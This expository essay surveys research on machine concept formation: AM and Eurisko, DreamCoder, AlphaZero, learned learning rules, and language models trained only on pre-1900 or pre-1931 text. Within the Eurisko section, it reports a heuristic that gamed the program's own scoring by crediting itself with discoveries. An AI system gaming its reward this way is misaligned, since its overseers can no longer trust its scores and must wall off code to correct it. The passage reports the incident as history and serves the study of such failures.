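If networks with different designs and data formed the same internal variables, this would suggest that the variables reflect the world rather than the peculiarities of one network. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening. Their platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, holds that as networks become larger and handle more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world. It resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but its support comes mainly from measurements.

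In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions in the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text, even though those models had not been trained on images. But the highest overlap was only about 16%, which they acknowledged could reflect either strong alignment with a lot of noise or large remaining differences.

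Rishi Jha and colleagues added more direct evidence in 2025 by training a program to translate the representations of one text model into those of another without any matching pairs of examples. This would be impossible if the two sets of representations were organised in unrelated ways. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that the usual measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

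Networks trained on physics also converge only partly. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) trained many copies of one network on problems in mechanics, each starting from different random parameters. The network could describe motion in Lagrange's way, Hamilton's way, or other ways that fit the data. As the copies learned from more physical systems, they tended to settle on the same theory, though sometimes they split into groups with different ones. Both classical descriptions appeared on textbook problems, and Lagrange's worked better on less standard ones. Training on varied systems therefore narrows the choice of theory more than training on a single system can, much as experience beyond orbits would favour Newton over Kepler. But people had designed the network around Lagrange's and Hamilton's descriptions, so training selected between theories that physicists invented long ago.

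Vision and language models might also converge because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth photographing or describing. A better test would compare networks trained on data that people have not selected, such as continuous recordings from instruments that measure things no human sense can detect. If those networks converged, it would be much stronger evidence that a variable they share reflects the world, and that variable might be one that nobody has named.

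## Experiments with programs that form concepts through search and play

A program that learns from the results of its own attempts needs less human-made data than a network that learns from photographs or video, but someone still has to decide what it can try and how to score each attempt. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s.

### AM and the language behind it

Douglas Lenat's program AM, described in *AM* (Lenat, 1976), explored elementary mathematics without a particular problem to solve. Lenat gave it 115 simple concepts, such as "set" and "equality", and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty at first. It kept a list of possible tasks and worked on the one with the strongest supporting reasons. Some heuristics filled slots, often by altering a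 definition, and others scored how interesting the results were. AM dropped the dull concepts and gave the most interesting ones their own forms, which created more slots to fill.

In simplified form, it reached prime numbers like this:

1. AM looked for equal sets and found very few. One heuristic loosens any condition that almost nothing meets, so AM loosened "equal" and arrived at "has the same length as", an early form of number.
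2. Once it had multiplication, a heuristic for interesting operations led it to the inverse, which is finding a number's divisors.
3. Another heuristic picks out extreme cases. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes.

AM also investigated numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. It could not prove anything, and it found no mathematics new to humanity on its own.

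Lenat later warned against making much of AM's "number", though it looks like an answer to Cao and Yang's question about apples and chairs. AM's starting concepts included the "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once. The prime factors of 12 form the bag {2, 2, 3}, whereas an ordinary set would lose one of the 2s. A program that starts with bags already has a natural way to represent arithmetic.

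He also came to think that AM had benefited from a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he used. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tests whether something is an example of it. For "set of sets", the code checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for "list of lists", which is also a meaningful concept. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so useful mathematical concepts tend to have short definitions in it, and a small change to a short definition often produces another useful concept.

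As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them rarely produced anything useful. It needed a new vocabulary that would make the definitions of its latest concepts short again, but it had no way to create one. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also ask where the meaning of such discoveries lies. If a language makes "prime number" easy to find by chance, the people who designed the language deserve some of the credit.

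Mitchell makes a related criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies. The program can match the solar system to an atom, but only after a person or another program has described both in logical statements. Choosing "revolves around" as a relation to record was a large part of finding the analogy.

Nobody established exactly which parts of AM were responsible for its success. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that the published descriptions did not match the program closely enough to tell. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for the field because researchers did not run the follow-up studies that would have explained its results. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

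### Eurisko and its loopholes

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts, so it could alter them too. At first the altered heuristics were nearly always useless, because each consisted of long blocks of code. Lenat divided the blocks among many small slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again.

Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot. While designing computer chips, the program filled the slot for a device's parts with dozens or even hundreds of entries, then replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. It defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Adding a slot is a small change of vocabulary, but it is the kind that AM needed.

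Eurisko became famous in 1981 for winning a national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage and other parts of the game. Eurisko then altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most of its opponents brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The program won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

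Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first win and the program with 40%. Each morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted bad heuristics and rewarded those he understood and liked. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game but no real insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

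Lenat thought that even a program with a realistic simulator of Newtonian physics might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's.

Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. It scored every heuristic's worth, and one new heuristic soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that this heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. He had to put some of the code where the program could not change it. Cao and Yang's highest level of AI would revise its own standards for judging concepts, and Eurisko is an early example of how that can go wrong.

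### How DreamCoder turns a fragment into a primitive

DreamCoder does automatically what AM could not, by building a vocabulary that keeps its new definitions short. It also replaces AM's many rules about what is interesting with a single measure, compression. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle of three phases:

1. **Solve tasks.** DreamCoder receives a set of tasks, many of them specified by a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. It searches for programs that solve them, trying the most probable ones first.
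2. **Extract shared fragments.** It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common, and adds a piece to its library if this reduces the total length of the library and the solutions.
3. **Train a search guide.** A neural network learns to predict which library functions a task is likely to need. Half of its training examples are solutions to real tasks. For the other half, DreamCoder generates random programs from its library, uses them to create new tasks, and solves those.

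Suppose that one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract 1 from every number. DreamCoder starts with no function for going through a list, so its two solutions are long:

- If the list is empty, stop. Otherwise, *double* the first number and do the same to the rest of the list.
- If the list is empty, stop. Otherwise, *subtract 1 from* the first number and do the same to the rest of the list.

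The two solutions differ only in the operation they apply to the first number. DreamCoder replaces that operation with a blank and stores the rest as a new function, which programmers call "map". The solutions then shrink to map(double) and map(subtract 1).

For example, suppose that the shared part takes 7 symbols and each operation takes 2, so the two solutions take 18 symbols in total. Storing map takes 8 symbols, including one for the blank, and each solution then takes 3, for a total of 14. A harder task might need an operation of 5 symbols. Without map, its solution has 12 symbols, and with 10 choices for each symbol there are 10¹² programs of that length. Map adds an eleventh choice for each symbol but shortens the solution to 6 symbols, so there are only 11⁶ programs of that length, or about 1.8 million. A search that can check a billion programs would therefore find the solution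 only if map is stored.

Finding the shared part is harder than this example suggests, because two solutions rarely contain it in the same form. DreamCoder has to rewrite them in equivalent ways until the shared part appears. In Ellis and colleagues' work on these same two tasks, there were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder can search them all in minutes because it stores only one copy of any part that many rewritings share.

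DreamCoder can build each new function from earlier ones. While learning from 109 tasks on lists, it first built a function that filters a list, then used it to build functions that find the largest number and the nth largest, and finally a program that sorts the whole list. The sorting program uses five function calls but would need 32 in the original language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years.

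DreamCoder also learned from numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, starting with little more than arithmetic and some functions for handling lists. After eight cycles it could express 93% of the laws and identities. It had built operations on vectors and a general form for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both gravity and the force between electric charges.

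People had already chosen the relevant variables in DreamCoder's data, as they had in BACON's. The laws came from revision sheets for school and medical-entrance exams, so they had a lot of structure in common. An inverse-square function was worth storing because Newton's and Coulomb's laws were both on the list. But nobody gave DreamCoder that function, and it went on to use functions it had made. For a limited set of tasks, this is strong evidence that a program can add to its own vocabulary.

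### Libraries made by language models and by people

Language models have made the first phase much easier, because they can often write a working program without a long search. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released Voyager, which uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It writes small programs for tasks such as making a tool, and stores the ones that work. LILO, a system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, combines a language model with a program that extracts shared code fragments. The model gives each fragment a name and a description, which helps it use the fragment correctly later. A good name helps because it connects the fragment to concepts the model learned from people, but that connection also makes it harder to tell how much of the vocabulary is new.

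A system can keep adding to its library without reusing what it stores. In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two systems that build libraries for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found that they hardly ever reused what they had stored. The systems' reported improvements seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several attempts.

Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) found in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* that people reuse what they build. They asked 30 people to reproduce 14 patterns on a grid by combining simple shapes, and let them save any intermediate shape for later. Saved shapes appeared in 21% of the steps for the first pattern and 87% for the last. The time people took on a pattern was much more closely related to how many possibilities a library-building program had to examine before finding a solution than to how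 many basic shapes the pattern contained, which made little difference.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led follow-up, tested whether people save shapes for future use. Another 30 people built 16 patterns in groups of four. Every pattern in a group combined the same hidden shape with some other shape, and starting from one pattern never made another in its group quicker to build. After the first pattern, the hidden shape has appeared only once, like many other fragments, so someone who only compresses past solutions has little reason to save it, but someone who guesses how the series will continue can save it straight away.

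The shapes that people saved compressed the full series, including later patterns, better than those chosen by a DreamCoder-style program or by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. But Hernandez Cano and colleagues scored the shapes that the group saved most often, which removes individual mistakes, so a typical person may have done worse. They showed that predicting future tasks would help, but they did not build a program that does this or show how to build one.

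Emanuele Sansone, who worked on both studies, also led work on a test in which AI models fold virtual paper into a target shape. Woods (2026) reports in *Origami and AI's Abstract Thinking with MIT CSAIL Postdoc Emanuele Sansone* that even the strongest models tested often got stuck after one or two folds. This result may be better evidence about spatial planning than about forming concepts, since a model could have the right concept of a fold and still plan badly. Sansone hopes to give models a library of folds to build on.

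### Go and chess from the rules alone

In board games, a program can create its own tasks by playing against itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned Go without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result, which improves later searches.

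AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later abandoned some of them for variations of its own. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a kind of chase that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them late in its training. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same general method for chess, shogi and Go.

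The researchers supplied AlphaZero with the rules, the search method and a network design suited to a grid. The rules matter most here because they provide a perfect simulator and perfect scoring, neither of which a scientist has. AlphaZero could try a move millions of times and always find out who won.

Even so, concepts learned through self-play can have gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned in a similar way. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mainly by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing it. Good human players can use the same strategy. KataGo seems to have learned when stones are safe in the positions that arose when it played itself, but not in general, much as Vafa's transformer learned its training task without learning Newton's mechanics.

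### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess that people did not already have. Their paper, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, meaning a particular weighted sum of them. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the two lines, they looked for a set of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

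v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each point of comparison. The weighted sum then measures something that the preferred line has more of.

Many such directions will be accidents, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught by training a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Second, they tested for novelty by passing AlphaZero's games and strong human games through the network and summarising each set with a limited number of patterns. A concept counted as new if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games.

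Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other examples, and attempted new puzzles. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only about a dozen puzzles per player, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer and the largest to about five. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The experiment also had no comparison group that studied strong AlphaZero moves chosen without regard to any concept, so the grandmasters might have improved because they picked up AlphaZero's general style or just got used to this sort of puzzle.

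The earlier filter gives some independent support, because the weaker version of AlphaZero also had to improve on positions it hadn't trained on. The study is still the best evidence that a machine can form concepts outside human practice and pass them on to people. If the gains hold up in a larger trial, they would be strong evidence against the idea that machines can only reproduce human concepts. They would be weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier as the DeepMind report defines it, since AlphaZero did not learn from human data. Chess also lacks the hidden variables and unreliable instruments that make new concepts harder to find in nature.

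### A learning rule with predictions of its own

AlphaZero developed its own ways to play using a learning rule that people had designed. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a program that discovered the learning rule itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually predicts quantities that researchers have defined, such as the total reward it can expect from a move, and a fixed formula updates those predictions. Oh and colleagues gave their agents additional outputs with no defined meaning. A second network took the events of a game as input and determined how to change both each agent's behaviour and these outputs.

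The researchers trained the second network on 57 Atari video games, adjusting it so that the agents that followed its instructions earned more reward. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games. It also did well on games that were not used to discover it, so it was not specific to Atari.

The researchers found that the undefined outputs often rose before important events, such as a large reward or a change in how certain the agent was about its next move. The outputs contained information that the agent's conventional predictions did not fully capture, and the rule used them in later updates. They are therefore useful and reusable across games, two of the main marks of a concept. But nobody has defined them beyond listing things they correlate with. Chen's variables for the double pendulum were similarly useful and hard to interpret.

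People still chose the games, the score and the general form of the rule, and they included some standard predictions alongside the undefined ones. The work is an example of AI improving AI research. It required no laboratory, so its pace depended on computing speed, though testing each candidate rule took a very large number of simulated games.

### What a fixed score cannot value

People set the goal for nearly all of these programs, whether it was compression, reward or winning. The programs therefore have the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe, because a fixed score cannot measure a concept's value for uses that nobody has imagined yet. Physicists introduced entropy in the nineteenth century to study heat, and Claude Shannon used a closely related quantity in 1948 to found information theory. No test set from the 1860s could have measured its value for that later use. Predicting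 future tasks, as people did with the grouped patterns, works when the next task resembles the last few, but it can't help much with a field that doesn't exist yet.

One proposal is to reward curiosity, which Cao and Yang consider the closest that existing theories come to valuing a change of concepts. The reward is the reduction in the number of bits needed to describe past experience:

reward = L(before learning) − L(after learning)

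If a new idea shortens the description of everything the agent has seen from 1,000 bits to 900, the reward is 100. Random noise brings no reward because no idea can shorten its description, and neither does a subject the agent has already mastered. The agent therefore looks for things it can learn but hasn't yet. As Cao and Yang point out, though, the reward depends on what the agent has experienced so far.

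These experiments suggest that AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless ideas, as human scientists collectively do. But keeping them makes the search much larger. In the earlier example, adding map to 10 primitives left 1.8 million programs of six symbols. If the library also contained 999 useless functions, there would be 1,010⁶, or about 10¹⁸. A good search guide would ignore most of those functions, but because it would have learned to do so from past tasks, it might also ignore the one function that a new field needs.

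The verifier gap may matter less if the score selects a learner instead of individual concepts. Understanding entropy did not help our ancestors reproduce, but natural selection produced brains that are good at forming concepts in general, and people later used them to think of entropy. Oh's learning rule is a small step in this direction, because the score rewarded success across many games and the undefined predictions emerged as a way to achieve it. This does not show that the same approach would produce scientific concepts, and evolution had far more time and variety than any training run.

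Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is running out of high-quality human data and that important discoveries lie outside that data anyway. If people score an agent's ideas by how good they look, the agent cannot learn an idea that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods from measurements of what their actions do, such as a patient's heart rate or a material's strength.

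They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A machine that had learned to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond the assumptions of its time, such a machine would have to make predictions, act, and see what happened. This is similar to Genewein and colleagues' remedy for the abstraction barrier. But measuring consequences doesn't close the verifier gap by itself, because someone still has to choose what to measure.

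Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build AI that learns from its own experience. Other researchers have applied part of this approach to language models. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one model both invents programming problems and solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model receives no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves. For any other problem, the reward is one minus its success rate, so a problem that it solves a quarter of the time gives 0.75. The model therefore keeps inventing problems that are hard for it but solvable.

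The model used no problems written by people in this stage of training, and it matched or beat similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of them. But it had already learned from human text during pretraining, the types of problem were fixed, and running the code gave it an answer almost immediately. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world will be slower, and they suggest that the delays could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

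## Experiments with language models that know nothing after a chosen date

Silver and Sutton guess that a machine trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have explained the world in Newton's terms. Genewein and colleagues similarly illustrate the abstraction barrier by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton and industrialization. They think it "highly improbable" that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

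A language model trained only on text from before Newton probably could not arrive at Einstein's theory of gravity, but no person could have done so either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein published his in 1915. Between those dates, physicists added the missing concepts a few at a time, usually with the help of new measurements. A fairer test is whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on falling bodies to universal gravitation. Nobody can run the experiment as described, because people before Newton did not write the trillions of tokens it requires.

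Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who argues that if someone in ancient Greece had given an AI all human knowledge of the time and asked it how to land on the Moon, it would have replied that the Moon is a god. However, the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the Moon was made of earth, and the training data would include his view too if it covered everything the Greeks wrote. Old text contains minority opinions, some of them correct, and the difficulty for a model is telling which ones deserve attention.

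### Versions of the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a later cutoff at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity by itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He called this the Einstein test. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he had asked whether a system could come up with relativity using the information Einstein had, and whether a system that plays Go could have invented Go. He thought the systems of the time were "still pretty far away" from this.

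Choosing 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight. A model with a 1911 knowledge cut-off is trained on nothing written after that year, so its training data could include both papers. The model would still have to find the geometry and the equations, but Zahavy's doubts are about Einstein's starting assumptions. To test whether a model could arrive at those assumptions, developers would need a cut-off before 1907.

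In a more detailed version of the test, developers submit their system, and a committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough that the developers could not have prepared for. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough and removes everything later. It gives the system an opening problem, worded so as not to reveal which facts turned out to matter. The experts then act as the system's research assistants and supply the result of any experiment it requests, if people could have performed it at the time. If an experiment was not possible then, the system may design another, which the experts have to carry out. The system passes if it reaches a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

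Letting the system ask for data is an improvement, because deciding what to measure is a large part of discovery. It also nearly removes the embodied bottleneck, because the experts can usually look up the answer in an archive, whereas Einstein's contemporaries waited years for some measurements. A result would therefore be evidence almost entirely about the abstraction barrier. The committee may find it hardest to recognise a good answer in unfamiliar terms, since two theories can make the same predictions with different concepts, and proving them equivalent can be difficult.

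### A small model trained on text from before 1900

So far, individuals and small groups have built more modest systems. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, from 2026, comes closest to an actual Einstein test. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. He then prompted it with the observations behind three discoveries:

- **Planck's law.** Hot bodies give off much less light at short wavelengths than the physics of the time predicted.
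- **The photoelectric effect.** Light can knock electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them any faster.
- **Relativity.** Experiments failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

Some of the model's answers resembled the historical ones. It proposed that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Hla considered the model too small to reason properly, though he saw glimpses of intuition in what it wrote.

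The answer about light is less new than it looks. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and many nineteenth-century books described his theory in order to reject it. What Einstein added in 1905 was a formula. Each quantum of light has an energy hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant, so the fastest electrons should leave the metal with energy

E = hν − W

where W is the energy an electron needs to escape. Brighter light contains more quanta, each with the same energy as before, which is why it releases more electrons without speeding them up. The formula also predicts that E rises in a straight line as the frequency increases, and Robert Millikan confirmed this about ten years later. "Definite quantities of energy" is a promising start, but it does not predict anything until someone connects the quantities to frequency.

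The prompts also helped the model by selecting the relevant observations. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that the speed of the electrons does not depend on the brightness of the light. Supplying this result was fair because Einstein had it, but he also had to decide that it mattered. Suppose that physicists in 1900 had 1,000 puzzling observations and that three of them pointed to a new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000, so a prompt that names the right three provides about 27 bits of help. It also gives the model a strong hint that existing physics is wrong.

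Researchers could measure this effect by giving a model equally puzzling observations that led nowhere. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. If a model responds to Blondlot's observations with equally bold new physics, its better answers may come from a habit of proposing dramatic ideas. A grader who knows the right theory can also read it into vague wording, so the grader should not know which prompt produced each answer.

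### Talkie-1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. That is nearly 50 times as many as for Hla's model, if each model was trained on its text once. In September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of this kind.

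Talkie cannot rediscover relativity or quantum theory, because both are in its training text. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. Turing's paper looks like the best of these for testing the abstraction barrier. His imaginary computing machine was a new primitive that could be checked without a laboratory, and the problem he used it to solve had been in print since 1928.

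The tests they have run are simpler. In one, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated talkie's prediction penalty in bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter. Suppose a 100-letter description has a penalty of 1 bit per byte if the event came before the cut-off and 1.2 if it came after. The later description's total penalty is 20 bits higher, which means the model gave it a probability about a million times lower. Talkie's penalty rose after the cut-off, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

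This measures how unfamiliar the later world's vocabulary and events are to the model. It is weak evidence about discovery, because a real discovery should also look improbable beforehand. A more useful test would compare true discoveries with false ones described in equally unfamiliar language. If a model trained on text from before 1931 consistently assigned higher probabilities to the true ones, its training would contain some information about which new ideas are worth pursuing, even if the model never produced those ideas.

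In the other test, Levine and colleagues examined whether a model that has never encountered a digital computer can learn to program one. They showed their models several short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly as they grew larger. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding line and changing one plus sign to a minus.

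Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the line contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that sometimes changed one at random would also find the answer within a few attempts. Even if they are right, the model applied an old idea, that subtraction undoes addition, in a new notation. This is useful evidence that language models can apply a known concept in an unfamiliar setting, but not that they can form a new one.

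When asked about the future, the models also mostly answer with old concepts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a classical Chinese model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. Its sentences were grammatical but completely wrong. But these models had only an unfamiliar word or a distant date, with no observations to reason from, and a well-read person from 1930 would not have done much better.

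### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues use the AI researcher Owain Evans's name "vintage" for models trained only on historical text. Later knowledge is hard to keep out of these models in practice, although Levine and colleagues describe them as "contamination-free by construction". An archive may give a modern document the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany.

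Yet according to The Decoder, talkie's output also describes a second world war as unlikely. A model can therefore produce an answer that seems free of later knowledge while some of that knowledge remains in its parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its own model, TypewriterLM, and others like it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The results were generally consistent with the models' cut-offs, but according to the paper, this does not rule out leaks. A modern language model selected the events and scored the answers, so the test favours events that are well represented in modern models.

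One paragraph from a modern physics textbook might help a model find quantum theory, so it is a greater danger to an Einstein test than a thousand stray references to famous events or people such as Roosevelt. Some newer tests come closer to what is needed. *Chronologic* (2026) contains 866 questions about the period from 1831 to 1930. Some require information that nobody had at the time, so a model should decline to answer them. Researchers could write similar questions about the discovery they plan to test. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

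Later knowledge can also enter the training text when researchers transcribe old books. Newer AI transcription is more accurate than ordinary scanning software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Ordinary software turns parts of the books into gibberish. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, for the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Researchers therefore have to choose between text that is hard to learn from and text that may reveal the discovery being tested, at least until they have accurate transcription software without modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues are developing such software.

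Leaks can also come from the training that turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Levine and colleagues started with old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judge how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this gives talkie some modern habits. For example, the smaller version answered in website-style lists after the training.

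Modern habits do little harm in a conversation, but in an Einstein test the judge would be a model already trained on text about relativity. It might rate replies that lean towards relativity slightly higher, without anyone intending it. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits, so a dozen ratings could in principle convey as much information as naming the three key observations out of a thousand. This kind of training uses far more than a dozen ratings. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as judges. Until then, a discovery experiment would be safer with a model without this tuning, even if it is awkward to question.

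### Hiding the names instead of the dates

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by disguising the problem they give to a modern model. In *AInstein* (2025), Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote known discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms and asked language models to reconstruct the solutions. A longer version of the study drew its problems from 1,214 papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models often found workable solutions and occasionally creative ones, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers framed the problem.

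The weakness of this approach is that the model may have read the original paper, or later work that takes its solution for granted. It may recognise the problem even without the terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined how much recognition matters by giving a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of explanations and asking which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. For instance, Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein had much the same equations for moving bodies, but Lorentz kept the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, while Einstein did without it.

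With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label, it was right in 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, with or without names, because the expression

(1 − v²)^(−1/2)

is recognisable whatever anyone calls v. (It gives the factor by which a moving clock runs slow, where v is the clock's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.) If the relativity trials are left out, the model was right in only 17 of the remaining 48 trials without names.

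This undermines any attempt to run an Einstein test by disguising relativity, since a model can recognise the theory from the algebra alone. The experiment does not show that the model's other successes came purely from memory, though. The researchers constructed two of the five cases as controls, so the model could hardly have remembered them. On those two, it was still right in 83% of trials with meaningful names and 25% of trials without them. Meaningful names seem to help a model reason as well as remember, just as a physicist would struggle with a problem in which "mass" and "charge" had become "x7" and "x12". Masking may therefore make a model look worse at discovery than it is.

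Another option is to test models on invented physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, takes models through induction, formulation, prediction and review in an unfamiliar physical framework. No textbook describes these worlds, so a model cannot recall their laws. But a person designed them, probably with existing concepts in mind, and a model could succeed by combining ideas it already has. The method is therefore a better test of whether a model can learn unfamiliar laws than of whether it can form a new primitive.

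### What a success or a failure would mean

If a model with a clean cut-off in 1906 chose which data to request and arrived at general relativity, this would refute the claim that models trained on human text cannot go beyond the concepts in it. It would not show that a model can discover concepts from raw data, because the physicists of 1906 had already turned their readings into masses, lengths and times. It also would not show how long the work would take in a new field, where the results are not already in an archive.

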